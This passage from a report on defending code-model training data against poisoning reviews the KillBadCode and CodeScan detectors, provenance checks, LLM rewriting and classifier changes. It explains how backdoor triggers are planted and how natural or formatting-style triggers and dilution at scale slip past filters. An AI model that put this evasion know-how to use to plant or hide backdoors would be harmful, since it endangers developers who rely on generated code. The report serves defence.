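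Sun and colleagues tested the detector on datasets for four tasks, including finding defects and searching for code, with five ways of planting a trigger in 1% of the training examples. It caught every poisoned example in all 20 combinations. Its false positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.4%. The paper's abstract gives an average of 8.30%, although the 20 published rates average just under 7%. At 8.3%, the detector would discard about eight clean examples for every poisoned one.

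A defect-finding model trained on the poisoned data gave the attacker's chosen answer on 99.2% of inputs with the trigger. After cleaning, the rate fell to 33.5%, close to the 30.8% for a model trained on clean data.

KillBadCode is fast but sensitive to the choice of tokeniser and language model. It took between 5 and 43 minutes per dataset, and the slowest had about 252,000 training examples. When Sun and colleagues used a tokeniser that splits code into larger pieces, the detector caught only 8.4% of the poison in the defect-finding data. When they replaced the simple language model with the much more capable CodeLlama, it flagged 92.9% of clean examples. Sun and colleagues explain that a capable model uses the wider context, so one odd token hardly stands out as improbable. KillBadCode also can't find triggers in comments.

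Scale is a bigger problem. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of examples, Tu and colleagues' 575 million Python files would take a single machine about 68 days, which is manageable. But suppose only 250 of those files are poisoned, and deleting the trigger lowers the surprise by 0.5 in each, for a total of 125. An ordinary token that appears in 10 million files and lowers the surprise by 0.001 in each totals 10,000. Ten such tokens would keep the trigger out of the top ten. Splitting the collection into batches the size of the largest test wouldn't help much. Only about one batch in nine would contain any poison, and because the detector always picks ten tokens, it would delete clean files from the others.

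Poison that reads naturally weakens the premise, although Sun and colleagues found that more natural triggers lowered the detector's recall only to about 95%. They argue that a very common trigger makes a weak backdoor because the model sees the same word in so many clean examples, and their test with one common word supports this. But Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor worked much better with an ordinary-looking file path than with a rare string, and Tran and colleagues used a formatting style as the trigger, which a detector can't remove by deleting a single token.

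Defective code doesn't need a trigger. The temperature function is made of ordinary tokens, so deleting one of them won't reveal the missing brackets. If machine-written poison is more predictable than human code, a check for naturalness might even favour the poison.

### Scanning the trained model

A curator could also check the finished model for planted flaws. CodeScan, the scanner in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, needs no access to the model beyond sending it text and collecting its output. The user has to choose a type of security flaw and provide the beginnings of harmless programs in which that flaw could appear. The tests used 20 of these beginnings for each type of flaw.

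CodeScan adds the same token to all 20 beginnings and has the model continue each one. If the model has learned a planted flaw, the flaw's first token tends to prompt the model to write the rest, even without the trigger. CodeScan converts each line of the results into a syntax tree, a diagram of the line's grammatical structure, and ignores details such as variable names. If the same structure keeps appearing, GPT-5 mini checks it for the chosen flaw. CodeScan then tries the next token in the vocabulary.

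The researchers tested 117 models. Among those with 7 billion parameters, CodeScan flagged all 84 that were poisoned and recovered the planted flaw in 81 of them. It wrongly flagged two of 27 clean models. Scanning a poisoned model for one type of flaw took 58 minutes on average. The scan stops when it finds something, so clean models can take longer. The researchers allowed up to six hours.

These models had all learned the flaw from fine-tuning data that was 1% to 5% poisoned. A flaw learned from a few hundred files during pretraining might leave a weaker pattern. The scanner also misses types of flaw that nobody thought to look for, and code that is wrong but not insecure.

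A scan after training can't save the cost of the training run. But developers could use the recovered flaw to search the training data for files with the same structure before training again. This is only a proposal, and the search would also find honest files with the same mistake.

### Where a file came from

Provenance checks ignore the text and consider who published it, where and when. They are cheap because collectors already have most of the information.

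The simplest method is to block known sources of poison. All the generated documents that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl came from three disclosed addresses, so blocking those three addresses would have removed them all. But when a crawler visits another website that runs a program called Miasma, the program forwards the crawler's request to Poison Fountain, and the output appears under an address that isn't on any list. Blocking web addresses also doesn't remove poisoned code that someone has uploaded to GitHub.

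Poison Fountain generates new output for every request, so a crawler could also fetch the same page twice and set it aside if the whole text had changed. This check is a proposal, and it would produce false alarms on news pages and forums. It might also miss generators that repeat their output. The archive captured pages from the blogger's maze 179 times but got only 55 different documents.

Curators could compare snapshots of a repository over time. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that some files in The Stack v2 had later versions with bug fixes, so using the latest version would remove some accidental bugs, but an attacker has no reason to fix a planted one. If an attacker took over a trusted repository, the latest version would be the dangerous one. Curators could wait a few months before accepting recent changes, to see whether the project reverses them. They would miss the newest code, and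 the delay would help only if somebody reviewed the changes.

A repository's history might also show whether anyone relies on it. Some developers already require a minimum number of stars, but *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* assumes that attackers can inflate a repository's popularity. The age of the author's account and the numbers of independent contributors and of other projects that use the code should be harder to fake. It is unknown how accurately these signals would identify poison.

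All of these signals count against newcomers and small specialist projects. That could be a serious problem for an obscure library, where an attacker needs only a few files to dominate what a model learns. A strict popularity rule might remove most of the honest examples and leave a patient attacker with a bigger share of the rest. Weighting files by their history would lose fewer of them than excluding every file below a threshold.

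### Rewriting instead of selecting

Curators can also keep imperfect files and have a language model rewrite them. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) compares this rewriting with selecting files by score. The researchers further trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on about 50 billion tokens, 8 billion of them code, and changed only the code between runs. The table shows how many HumanEval problems each model solved after this training.

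| Python code used | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Starting files | 36.9% |
| Only files with valid syntax | 37.9% |
| Also passed the linter | 39.5% |
| Also rated at least 6 out of 10 for style by Llama 3.3 70B | 39.5% |
| Passed the linter, then rewritten for style by Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6% |

Rating the files for style added almost nothing after the linter. Having the same model rewrite them instead raised the result by nine points and took only 22% more computing than rating them. A second rewrite to make every file efficient and self-contained added another five or six points. The finished dataset beat Stack-Edu's Python code by 17.0 points.

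That comparison is weak evidence about everyday programming, because short, complete, instructive functions look a lot like HumanEval's problems, although the developers found no copies of those problems in their data.

Whether a model removes a flaw when rewriting code depends on its instructions and on whether it detects the flaw. The style rewrite is not meant to change what a program does. An undetected flaw would remain, and the clearer names, type annotations and better description would make it look even more trustworthy. Models trained on the restyled code still generated code that imported nonexistent libraries and called undefined functions.

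The further rewrite was partly a response to those errors. Its instructions require working code with no outside dependencies, so it might repair a call to an invented function, or it might supply plausible but wrong code instead. The developers checked the syntax of 100,000 rewritten files and found errors in only 0.46%, but the temperature function would pass that check.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. After the style rewrite, results on MBPP, another set of programming problems, fell by about ten points. According to the developers, their model had learned to replace unconventional function names with standard ones, so tests that called the functions by their original names failed.

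None of these benchmarks measures security, and the developers list insecure coding patterns as a remaining risk. The closest evidence comes from Graf and colleagues' web pages, where rewriting removed nearly all the triggers but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. A wrong formula is more like a claim than a trigger, because it makes sense to a reader who doesn't know the correct one.

Curators could measure how often rewriting repairs or breaks code by rewriting a set of working and defective programs, then running unit tests on the results. If 5% of the files in a collection are defective, and rewriting repairs 40% of those but breaks 3% of the sound ones, it would repair 2% of all files and break 2.85%. The collection would end up with slightly more defective files than before.

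If a language model rewrote every file before scoring, all the code would be polished, so a poisoned file would gain little by being tidy. But the style rewrite alone would take about 650,000 GPU hours for Tu and colleagues' Python files, and the resulting code would reflect that one model's habits.

### Changing the classifier

Developers could also repair the quality classifier. As defences against poisoned code, the changes below are mostly proposals, though text curators have tried parts of some for other reasons.

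The annotator model's rubric could include a separate score for security and correctness, so that good comments couldn't make up for flawed code. This is more promising than it was when Hugging Face built Stack-Edu, because recent models are better at detecting flaws. The weak point is the small classifier trained on these scores, which can easily miss a flaw that depends on one argument or a pair of brackets. If database code loses points more often than other code, the classifier may also learn to mark down all database code, including the safe files. Developers could catch flaws that the classifier misses by having the large model check each file that passes, but this would cost more.

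Authorship can't help a classifier separate good code from ordinary code if both reference sets contain the same share of machine-written files. Suppose a language model wrote 95% of the good examples and 5% of the ordinary ones, and the classifier can detect only whether a file is machine-written. It would give machine-written files a score of 0.95 and human-written files 0.05. If half of each set were machine-written, all files would score 0.5.

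Nait Saada and colleagues used a similar fix to correct a preference for short web documents. Balancing authorship is harder, because the machine-written files might still have more comments or resemble exercises more closely. Xion and Nejdl also found that training retrieval models on human text doesn't always make them favour it. Matching the groups on style and genre as well would help, but would leave fewer suitable files.

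**Scoring by passage.** Scoring each function separately and using the lowest score would stop a long, good file from hiding a bad passage. It would also multiply false alarms. If each passage in a clean file has a 2% chance of failing by mistake, a file with 20 passages has a 33% chance of failing:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

Scoring each passage separately would help against garbled insertions in good files, but not against a fluent function with a wrong formula, because that function would score well by itself. To avoid discarding too much good code, a curator could lower the threshold or remove only the failing passage, though code often stops working when a piece is missing.

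Requiring a file to pass two classifiers can favour poisoned code more than using one does. Suppose each classifier keeps 20% of clean files and 60% of poisoned ones, and their decisions are independent within each group. Both would pass 4% of the clean files and 36% of the poisoned ones, raising the enrichment ratio from 3 to 9. Adding a second classifier helps only if at least one of the two scores poisoned files lower than clean ones. A second model trained on similar ratings probably wouldn't. A security check, a test of whether the code runs or a measure of the repository's history would be a better second filter.

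Developers could keep the matched sound and defective files from the paired test described earlier, and run every new filter on them before using it.

Pairs make a small difference easier to detect, because the comparison depends only on pairs where the filter keeps one version and rejects the other. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the filter keeps only the sound version in 80 and only the defective version in 40. The pass rates differ by just 4 percentage points, but a split of 80 to 40 is unlikely to be chance.

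The test would need files too new for the filter's developers to have trained on, and those files should contain security flaws as well as simple mistakes. Publishing the whole set would let outsiders repeat the measurement, but developers might then tune their filters to those files, so part of the set could stay private. The set would cost little compared with a training run, since most of the work is writing the programs and their unit tests.
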